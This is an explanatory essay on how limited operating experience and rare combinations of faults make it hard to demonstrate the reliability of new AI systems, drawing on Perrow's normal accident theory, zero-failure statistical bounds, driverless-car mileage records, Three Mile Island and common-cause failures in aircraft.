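# Limited operating experience with new AI systems and the difficulty of foreseeing unexpected combinations of failures

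## What operating experience is and how little of it new AI systems have

Operating experience is what people learn about a system from its actual use, rather than from tests, models and calculations. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power depend on it because new technologies often fail in ways that nobody anticipated, and some of those failures appear only after long use under varied conditions. Such experience is hard to build up for AI systems such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and increasingly act on a user's behalf. Companies put these models into very wide use within months, change them often and retire them after a year or two, so each version has a short operating record.

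The best-known description of the problem of the short record comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He had studied the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where more than half of one reactor's core melted. In 1984 he published *Normal Accidents*, a book on why certain technologies are bound to have accidents that no one foresees. In it he asked why there had not been more catastrophic reactor accidents, and suggested that large reactors had not run long enough for the worst ones to happen. The usual explanation was that backup systems keep any one malfunction from growing into a disaster, which Perrow thought too simple because several malfunctions can happen at once.

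By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of operating experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Fewer than 35 of those came from plants as large as Three Mile Island, according to a review of *Normal Accidents* for an Ohio University course. A 1985 review of the book in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law adds that differences in reactor type and manufacturer reduce the usable experience further. Experience with a small reactor applies to a large one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and experience carries over best when designers change very little (the sociologist John Downer calls this design stability).

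The argument makes the 500 reactor-years weak evidence of safety, but not evidence of danger. Some forecasts from those years were nonetheless pessimistic. In the 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the next 400 reactor-years, or one for every 25. According to the Columbia review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island before 2005 at fifty percent or more, and American plants reached 2005 without one. The Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, but in the Soviet Union and in a reactor of a different design. Perrow did not claim it as confirmation, and in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, attributed it to large and avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Perrow also did not treat a lack of experience as sufficient reason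 to give up a technology. The book's case for abandoning nuclear power also rested on how many people a single accident could harm.

### Faults, failures and how they combine

A fault is something wrong in a part of a system, and a failure occurs when the part or the system doesn't do what it is meant to do. A smoke alarm with a dead battery has a fault, but the failure occurs when there is smoke and the alarm doesn't sound, which may be months later. Exposure is how much a system has been used, such as the number of miles a car has been driven. Operating conditions are the circumstances of that use, including the users, the tasks, the surroundings and any connected systems. A car driven ten thousand miles on dry motorways has the same exposure as one driven ten thousand miles on icy lanes with a trailer, but the conditions are very different.

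A system has what Perrow calls interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand. A house has a little of it if the freezer and the hall heater happen to share a fuse, because switching on the heater can blow the fuse and thaw the food in another room. Tight coupling, also Perrow's term, means that a change in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time to intervene, as when cars drive nose to tail at speed and the first one brakes. A system can have either property without the other, though nuclear plants have both. Perrow's encyclopedia entry gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled but simple system, since a break is easy to understand even though nobody can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because there is time to find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

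An unexpected failure combination is a set of two or more faults or conditions that are each tolerable alone but cause harm together, and that nobody had foreseen occurring together. Perrow gives the example of a bad morning, which the Psych Safety website retells in its summary of *Normal Accidents*. On the day of an interview, someone's coffee pot breaks, and they then leave their car keys behind a locked door. The spare key is out on loan, a neighbour's car will not run because its generator has failed, and a strike has stopped the buses. Each problem had a backup, but nobody had planned for needing all the backups at once. Perrow adds that such interactions are rare even in complex systems, where most of what happens is planned and visible. Their rarity is a large part of why it takes so much use of a system to find them.

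### Volume, calendar time and variety

Operators usually measure experience in a single unit, such as flight hours or miles. This conflates the amount of use, the calendar time it spanned and the variety of conditions, each of which reveals different failures.

A high volume of use exposes failures that have a small, constant chance of occurring on each use. A fault that spoils one request in a million will appear about once in three years in a system that handles a thousand requests a day, and three thousand times a day in one that handles three billion. High volume also lets people estimate failure rates. Perrow's 1981 article reports that ammonia plants, by then a mature part of the chemical industry, had ten or eleven shutdowns a year and one fire per plant every eleven months. Estimating such rates with any confidence takes many plant-years of operation.

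Some failures appear only after enough calendar time has passed for something to age, drift or be forgotten. The steel of a reactor vessel grows brittle under years of neutron radiation, so running ten new reactors for one year teaches an operator nothing about a vessel in its tenth year. Knowledge can also be lost as staff leave. *Normal Accidents* quotes an engineer at a chemical plant after a catastrophic overheating failure. The start-up procedure assumed that lowering the fuel pressure would always change the temperature that operators were watching, and the staff learned only after the failure that this was untrue over part of the range. The engineer blamed "lack of operating experience and incomplete mechanical diagnosis" and feared that the lesson would be lost as people left. A listener objected that the plant's newness wasn't the problem, since operators of older plants were struggling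 too. Both could be right, because years of operation help only if someone finds out why the plant malfunctions and later operators still know the reason.

Operating a system under varied conditions reveals failures that occur only in particular circumstances. In another of Perrow's cases, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans, and oil leaked into the engine room and exploded. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place. Its listed depth also came from a time when the channel was deep, and nobody had corrected it for the seasons when the river is lower. Ships could have passed at high water any number of times without revealing the depth error.

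US chemical plants are a larger example, with many years of high-volume operation. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. According to Perrow's entry, none of them became a disaster like Bhopal because the other conditions (the wind, a population close by, no warning) did not coincide.

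### AI systems in late 2026

By volume, AI is already among the most heavily used technologies. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, passed one billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The best figure for daily use is older. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025. Even at that rate, ChatGPT receives a trillion messages in eleven months.

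A mishap that affects one message in a billion would therefore happen about three times a day. Exposure becomes experience only when someone notices the failure and reports it.

Time per version looks very different. OpenAI publishes the dates on which it will cut off outside developers' access to each model, and the models' full names carry a date that marks roughly when each entered service. A *Deprecation notice* on the company's developer forum adds one of its early agents, a preview model for operating a computer. (An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps with little human direction.)

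| Model | Date in the model's name | Shutdown date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | about 29 months |
| Computer-use preview | 11 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | about 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | about 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | about 16 months |
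| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | about 16½ months |

These figures are generous because they run to the last day of access, and many users will have moved to a newer model well before then. GPT-5.1 arrived fourteen weeks after GPT-5. For a few customers the figures could be slightly low, since OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. GPT-5 will have gone through only one April, and so one American tax season. Problems that need a second year to develop, such as a slow change in how people rely on the model, have hardly had the chance to appear with GPT-5.

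The conditions in which the models operate change even faster. OpenAI's *Changelog* for the first week of November 2026 lists two new image models, a model for security research, and outbound phone calls for every organisation that uses the GPT-Live voice system. A voice model that can now make phone calls is operating under new conditions, whatever its earlier record.

A billion people bring widely varied problems to these systems, but most of the use is of a few kinds. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises a 2025 study in which OpenAI and a Harvard economist examined 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Writing made up 28 percent, guidance another 28 percent and looking for information 21 percent. Use also differs a good deal between countries, according to OpenAI's own report, OpenAI Signals. The language chart in OpenAI's *How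 ChatGPT adoption has expanded* leaves out languages with fewer than a million active users.

The record mostly lacks unusual conditions. In 16 months, a model is used during few crises, such as a bank run or a war, that change what everybody asks for on the same day. It is also used for few tasks that last for months, and no model in the table could have carried a three-year project from start to finish. Settings where many agents from different owners act on each other are newer still. OpenAI's always-on agent, Dots, began reaching paying users worldwide only in December 2026, according to Faisal. A trillion short exchanges between one person and one model are excellent evidence about how such exchanges go, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that runs all month among other agents, much as experience with small reactors was weaker evidence about Three Mile Island.

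### Who has applied Perrow's theory to AI

In his encyclopedia entry from the early 2000s, Perrow listed software failures among the risks that people were only then starting to recognise. Matthijs Maas wrote a 2018 conference paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents", and Alan Chan wrote a 2021 workshop paper on normal accident theory and the loss of control. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy build on both in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They share Maas's worry that the pressure to release before competitors reduces testing, and Chan's worry that models do badly on data unlike what they learned from.

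Bianchi and colleagues keep Perrow's two factors, complexity and coupling, and add availability and incompleteness. They use machine translation to illustrate growing complexity. Older systems worked in separate steps, with a check after each that could stop an error, while newer ones do the whole job inside a single network without those checks. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, so a failure can start anywhere. Incompleteness means that people use models even though they are accurate only up to some level. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time.

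The essay argues by analogy, without failure rates to support it. It also counts Chernobyl as an accident of the kind Perrow had outlined, though Perrow rejects this in his own entry. It is also inconsistent about coupling, the property that matters most. In one place it describes AI systems as "increasingly coupled", but in another it says they are not tightly coupled yet, because few systems connect one model to another. Its chart places the AI of the day on the loose side and future AI on the tight side.

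Bianchi and colleagues were reassured that AI systems were specialised for individual tasks, but most people now use systems that are not. The expectation of tighter coupling has proved more accurate, since models now place phone calls and run continuously as agents. For a car that takes spoken commands, Bianchi and colleagues proposed a confirmation screen where a person must approve an operation before it goes ahead. This would loosen the coupling with few drawbacks. But a company selling an always-on agent has some reason to show its customers as few of these screens as possible.

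## What a record without failures can prove

A run of successes puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, and a little algebra is enough to find that limit. Suppose that every trial (a reactor-year, a flight, a mile) carries the same small chance p of failure, and that no trial affects another. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a high failure rate can have a long clean record only by luck, and statisticians conventionally stop accepting luck as an explanation when its chance falls below one in twenty. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record is then the value of p for which

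(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the zero-failure bound at 95 percent confidence is p ≈ 3/n. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50 percent, 0.7.

Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower.

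Perrow's reactor figures show how much the upper bound depends on which reactor-years are counted. Three Mile Island released little radiation, so the industry's 500 reactor-years still included no catastrophe of the kind that worried Perrow. Counting all 500 gives a bound of 3/500, or 0.6 percent per reactor-year. Counting only the 35 from large plants gives 3/35, or about 8.6 percent (the exact equation gives 8.2). For a hundred large reactors, the first bound allows at most one catastrophe about every 20 months, while the second allows at most eight or nine a year. Nobody believed the true rate was anywhere near the second bound, but their reasons came from engineering rather than the operating record.

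### One failure in a billion hours

The most often quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

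A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A single system that just met the requirement would run that long, on average, before it failed. To show by the zero-failure bound that it met the requirement, it would have to run three times as long, about 342,000 years, without a failure. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Littlewood and Strigini's figures imply that the 1,000 aircraft would fly roughly 100 million hours in their 30 years. If they reached the end of their service lives without a catastrophic failure, the bound would be 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is still thirty times looser than the requirement.

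Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli did the calculation for a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, ten copies tested at the same time would take an average of 114,155 years to produce one failure between them, and ten thousand copies would take 114 years.

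Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can also require impractically long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times. Testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, which leaves the rare ones. In data on some large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only another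 long period of running can rule out.

Redundancy doesn't make the estimate reliable either. Suppose that three separately written programs vote on every decision, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose a shared misunderstanding makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. As Butler and Finelli note, engineers could test the system for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent, and underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already given reason to doubt independence. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

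These results rule out proof of extreme reliability but allow proof of more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Safety systems that act only in an emergency are good candidates, because engineers can simulate many emergencies in sequence. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, the software-based part of the protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. By the bound, about 4,600 tests without a failure would show, at 99 percent confidence, that the system met this target.

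A system can meet a requirement long before anyone can demonstrate it, and aviation has become very safe without that proof. In a June talk, Strigini (2025) recalled that Littlewood had asked in the 1980s how Airbus's one-in-a-billion requirement had turned into a claimed fact. Strigini also described scheduled air travel as remarkably safe.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the bound to driverless cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had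 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles in six years.

More common harms are easier to rule out. To show that they match the human rate of reported injuries, the same hundred cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months. For reported crashes, they would need to drive 1.6 million miles without one, which would take about a month.

The 275 million miles is a best case because it requires that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate is as low as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, and even then the comparison would miss an improvement of that size half the time. Reducing the misses to one in five takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the hundred cars. Telling the rates apart takes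 more miles the closer they are, and showing a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion.

The death rate for human drivers also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better. Many of their crashes and injuries go unreported. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before selling self-driving cars, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods they used.

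### What prior belief adds

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its engineers have run simulations and inspected the design, and the car may have a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. The assessor uses it to give each possible failure rate a probability before the road test (the prior), then adjusts the probabilities as the car covers more miles. But when there are few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate.

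Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Assessors state only the part of the prior that they can justify. The method then uses the complete prior that is least favourable to the car while still fitting what they stated.

In the main example, the assessor is 90 percent confident before any road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and assumes almost nothing about the remaining 10 percent. The least favourable assumption is a 10 percent chance that the car is very slightly worse than a human driver, since a much worse car would soon cause a death. The odds in favour of the safe car therefore start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. A record of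 69 million miles without a death does this, because the safe car has a 99 percent chance of such a record and the human-level car has a 47 percent chance. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which requires 476 million miles without a death, far more than the RAND figure.

The reduction of 206 million miles thus comes entirely from the prior, and 90 percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a strong belief about a car that has not yet driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues think that such confidence would have to rest on parts of the car that don't use machine learning, such as the simple backup, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. They say that justifying beliefs this strong is an unsolved problem. The prior also means that no number of clean miles would support a claim that the car is more than 100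 times safer.

A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. In the classical calculation, one failure raises the 3 in the bound to 4.7 and the 275 million miles to about 435 million. In the conservative Bayesian formula, one death raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues' own example, for a stricter claim of about four deaths per billion miles, requires 3.88 billion miles.

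The reason is that the least favourable prior changes once somebody has died. The assessor never said how much safer than the hundredfold goal the car might be. It could be practically perfect, killing people only through freak mechanical failures, in which case it would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet. Under that assumption, a human-level car is about ten million times more likely to have caused the death, and it takes a very long run without another death to outweigh that. Part of the jump therefore comes from the method's caution. An assessor who believed that the safe car was exactly 100 times safer would need about 500 million miles after one death, which is still seven times the original requirement.

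### How many trials are in a million chatbot sessions

All of these figures depend on the conditions set at the start: the trials are independent, the system and its circumstances stay the same, and somebody notices the failures. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Xingyu Zhao, who also led the work on road testing, examines how well chatbots meet these conditions.

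Suppose a company's staff hold a million sessions with a chatbot and find no serious error. If every session counts as a separate trial, the bound on the rate of serious errors is 3 in a million. But office work is repetitive. If the sessions consist of 2,000 kinds of request, each repeated 500 times, and sessions of the same kind always succeed or fail together, the company has run only 2,000 trials. The bound is then 3 in 2,000, which is 500 times weaker.

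Real sessions are seldom correlated that strongly, but even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the evidence they provide. Survey statisticians roughly correct for grouped data by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With groups of 500 and a correlation of 0.1, the million sessions provide about as much evidence as 20,000 independent ones.

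Zhao lists several sources of such links. Sessions may come from the same user or concern the same incident, such as a billing error that sends thousands of customers to the chatbot in one afternoon. They may also draw on the same snapshot of retrieved documents or the same stored results. Within a conversation, each answer affects the next question. Success with one wording is also limited evidence about even a slightly different one. Zhao cites a study in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of one of Meta's LLaMA models by up to 76 percentage points.

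More tests without failures don't necessarily justify more confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao analysed the extreme case, in which the first test result determines all the others. A system that misses a target of one failure in 10,000 can then pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999. They also modelled an assessor who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that results are linked in this way. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rises for a while, peaks and then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because an assessor would also see a very long perfect record if the tests were too easy or if nobody was detecting the failures.

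Even a large and varied record may not apply to a particular user. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths like the easier set would get a wrong answer about 13 percent of the time. With the mix reversed, the same model would be wrong about 41 percent of the time. Other changes in circumstances have similar effects. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an extended version of the road-testing work, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) allow the failure rate to change when a car moves to another country or gets a major software update. A chatbot's record can stop applying after a change to the model, its standing instructions, its filters or the documents it consults, and the people relying on the record may not hear about the change.

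Unnoticed failures weaken the bound, which is inversely proportional to the share of failures that users notice. If users catch only one serious error in ten, n sessions with no reported errors give a bound of 30/n instead of 3/n. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for cars, because a wrong answer may look right, while a crash is hard to miss. Zhao describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions were right more often but also gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked.

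Zhao proposes making narrower claims, each about one group of users, one version of a service and one kind of failure. In an invented example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it is 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of billing conversations end in a serious failure. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8 percent with an upper limit of 2.9 percent, so the company shouldn't accept the model yet, although it may well be good enough. Nobody has validated the whole procedure, and Zhao leaves agents to future work. For an agent, one trial might be an entire mission with all its intermediate actions, so the same amount of use would supply fewer trials.

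### What 271 million driverless miles support

Waymo began with Google's 55 test cars, and by the end of June 2026 its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. An earlier Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million through March. In a few years of commercial service, the fleet has driven nearly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock thought impractical to drive in testing.

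The company compares its cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the areas where it operates. From its published differences one can recover the approximate counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent fewer |

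Waymo takes its own crash figures from the reports it must by law file with the US road safety regulator, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the same cities. They exclude freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which the government estimates at 32 percent of the total. Waymo does not make this correction to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

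This is the company's own analysis, and the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo publishes the identifying numbers of the crash reports, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. With three serious crashes on record, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is about nine, which is still about 85 percent below the human figure. The record is strong evidence that, on ordinary streets in the five cities it covers, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. The advantage was larger at intersections, where the cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, than in rear-end collisions, where they had 88 against an expected 169.

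The evidence weakens quickly as claims get narrower. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. The zero-failure bound shows how much the strength of that evidence differs among the three cities.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest compatible rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
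| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is convincing by itself, and the Austin record barely is. In Atlanta, cars somewhat more dangerous than human drivers could easily have had the same clean record. The case for the cars in Atlanta therefore depends on the records from the other cities, and using those records assumes that the cars drive much the same way everywhere.

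Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths, which its comparison combines with serious injuries. Its 271 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's standard would require even if nobody had died. After one death, the standard would require about 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in the first half of 2027 at the pace of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update. However, Kalra and Paddock's figure covers every kind of American road, and a fair comparison would need a death rate for city streets. Waymo's total also includes miles driven over several years as the software changed, so the latest version accounts for only some of them.

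Even a much longer record of this kind would be weak evidence about events that affect many cars at once. The cars in a fleet share software, so a fault that matters only in unusual circumstances, such as a flood during a power cut, could make hundreds of them fail together. That fault has been tested only as many times as a flood has coincided with a power cut, even if the cars have driven millions of miles in ordinary traffic.

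## Why combinations of faults are the last failures to appear

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot, and its engineers have listed conditions that might cause trouble, such as a message in two languages, an out-of-date order record or a very long conversation. Each condition is present in 1 percent of sessions, independently of the others. A failure that needs only one condition will appear about once in 100 sessions, and the shop will probably see it on the first day. A failure that needs two particular conditions at once will appear about once in 10,000 sessions (0.01 × 0.01), and each additional condition required makes it another 100 times rarer.

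Combinations also far outnumber individual conditions. The number of ways to choose three conditions out of forty is (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1), or 9,880.

| Conditions needed | Possible combinations | How often a given one appears | Average wait at 1,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | once in 100 sessions | about 2 hours |
| 2 | 780 | once in 10,000 | 10 days |
| 3 | 9,880 | once in a million | 2.7 years |
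| 4 | 91,390 | once in 100 million | 274 years |

About one session in 133 contains at least three of the conditions, so the shop's staff will see seven or eight such sessions a day. Nearly all of them will be harmless, and each day's sessions will cover only a few of the 9,880 triples. The shop would need about 12 million sessions, or 33 years, for a 95 percent chance of meeting every triple at least once. The same chance of meeting every set of four would take nearly 4,000 years. Meanwhile, the engineers find and fix the failures that need only one condition, so a growing share of the remaining failures need several.

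Combinations appear much sooner in a heavily used service. If each of ChatGPT's 3 billion daily messages counted as a session, and each condition were present in 1 percent of sessions, a given set of four conditions would appear together thirty times a day. But many conditions are present in far fewer than 1 percent of sessions. If each were present in one session in 1,000, the four would appear together once in a trillion messages, or about once every eleven months.

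### Conditions that arrive together

Real conditions are seldom independent. Suppose a breakdown of the shop's payment system affects one session in 1,000. During the breakdown, half of the customers paste in error messages, half of the order records are out of date, and half of the time no human colleague is free to take over. All three conditions then coincide in an eighth of the affected sessions, or one session in 8,000. Each condition can still be present in only 1 percent of all sessions, so multiplying the three rates would give one in a million, and the true figure is 125 times higher. With a fourth condition of the same kind, it would be more than 6,000 times higher.

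The shared cause makes the combination more common without necessarily making it quicker to find. One session in 1,000 amounts to about nine hours a year, which may all fall in a single night. A chatbot that enters service the next morning can run for most of a year before the combination occurs, and then it may occur some 45 times in one night. Correlation also makes some combinations rarer or impossible, since a customer's message can't be both a single word and very long.

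Ordinary software shows the same pattern, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When use of an application jumps, components that have run for months without trouble start to fail. New customers may have account records with combinations of values that had never occurred before, or the application may be running with a different operating system and database.

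### Three Mile Island, step by step

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small and familiar fault. Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps that sent water to its steam generators stopped. The probable cause was perhaps a cup of water that had leaked into a control system, according to an Ohio University *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*. Water had leaked into the same system at least twice before. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so without the pumps the reactor began to heat up. Eight seconds later, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction, as designed. The radioactive material in the core kept giving off heat, initially at about 6 percent of the earlier rate.

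Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost supply, but a closed valve blocked each of the two pipes they fed. Workers had closed both valves for a routine test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found and opened the valves after eight minutes.

The rising pressure had meanwhile opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that uses a cushion of steam to control the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light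 to mean that the valve had closed, but cooling water was still pouring out through it.

The operators also had no instrument that showed how much water was in the core, according to the US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, so they judged it from the water level in the pressurizer. That usually worked, but as the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

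About two minutes into the accident, pumps automatically began forcing some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a shock wave could burst a pipe. When they saw its water level rising, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. This was a reasonable response given their training and what the instruments showed, but it led to the destruction of the core. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

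There were signs that the valve was open, but the operators had explanations for them. The pipe below the valve was hot, but it had run hot for some time because one of the valves leaked a little, so the staff had learned from operating experience to ignore what was now a correct sign. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. Somebody finally shut a backup valve after two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost 32,000 gallons, over a third of its cooling water.

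The number of faults in an accident depends partly on who counts them. Perrow counted four in the first thirteen seconds of the Three Mile Island accident: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week after the accident, listed six human, design and mechanical failures. One could also argue for fewer than four, since the eight minutes without emergency water did not significantly affect the outcome except by distracting the operators.

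Multiplying the separate probabilities of the faults, however one counts them, would badly understate the danger, because each step after the pumps stopped made the next one more likely. A loss of water to the steam generators was one of the things that opened the relief valve, and the valve could stick open only after it had opened. The light was misleading only when the valve stuck. The stuck valve also raised the pressurizer level, which prompted the operators to reduce the flow.

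The control room crew said afterwards that they had never encountered this combination of events, either in the plant or in a simulator. It was not completely unforeseeable, though. According to the commission, the probability estimated in a 1974 government study meant that the industry should have expected such an accident within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. A similar near miss had also occurred at another plant eighteen months earlier. The regulator had focused mostly on large pipe breaks, although the 1974 study found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences.

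### Backups that fail together

Engineers protect systems against single faults by adding backups that can do a part's work if it fails. This redundancy also lets them claim reliability that they could never demonstrate in a test. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, two such parts have a one in 100 million chance of both failing. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that this calculation appears to improve reliability ten-thousandfold without further testing. As with the three voting programs, the calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently.

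In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash, which clogged them within minutes. The crew managed to restart them only after gliding down out of the cloud. A 747 could fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry considered losing all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The incident was a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason.

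The shared cause can also come from inside the machine. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps, power sources and fluid. The pilots were left with almost no control. Maintenance can also cause separate parts to fail together. All the engines of a Lockheed L-1011 once failed on the same flight because the same staff had serviced them and left the same seals out of each one.

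Adding backups can even make disaster more likely. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent, mostly from explosions but partly from both engines stopping. With four engines, the chance that all of them stop almost disappears, but twice as many engines can explode, so the chance of disaster rises to about 4 percent. Boeing has made the same argument, with much smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

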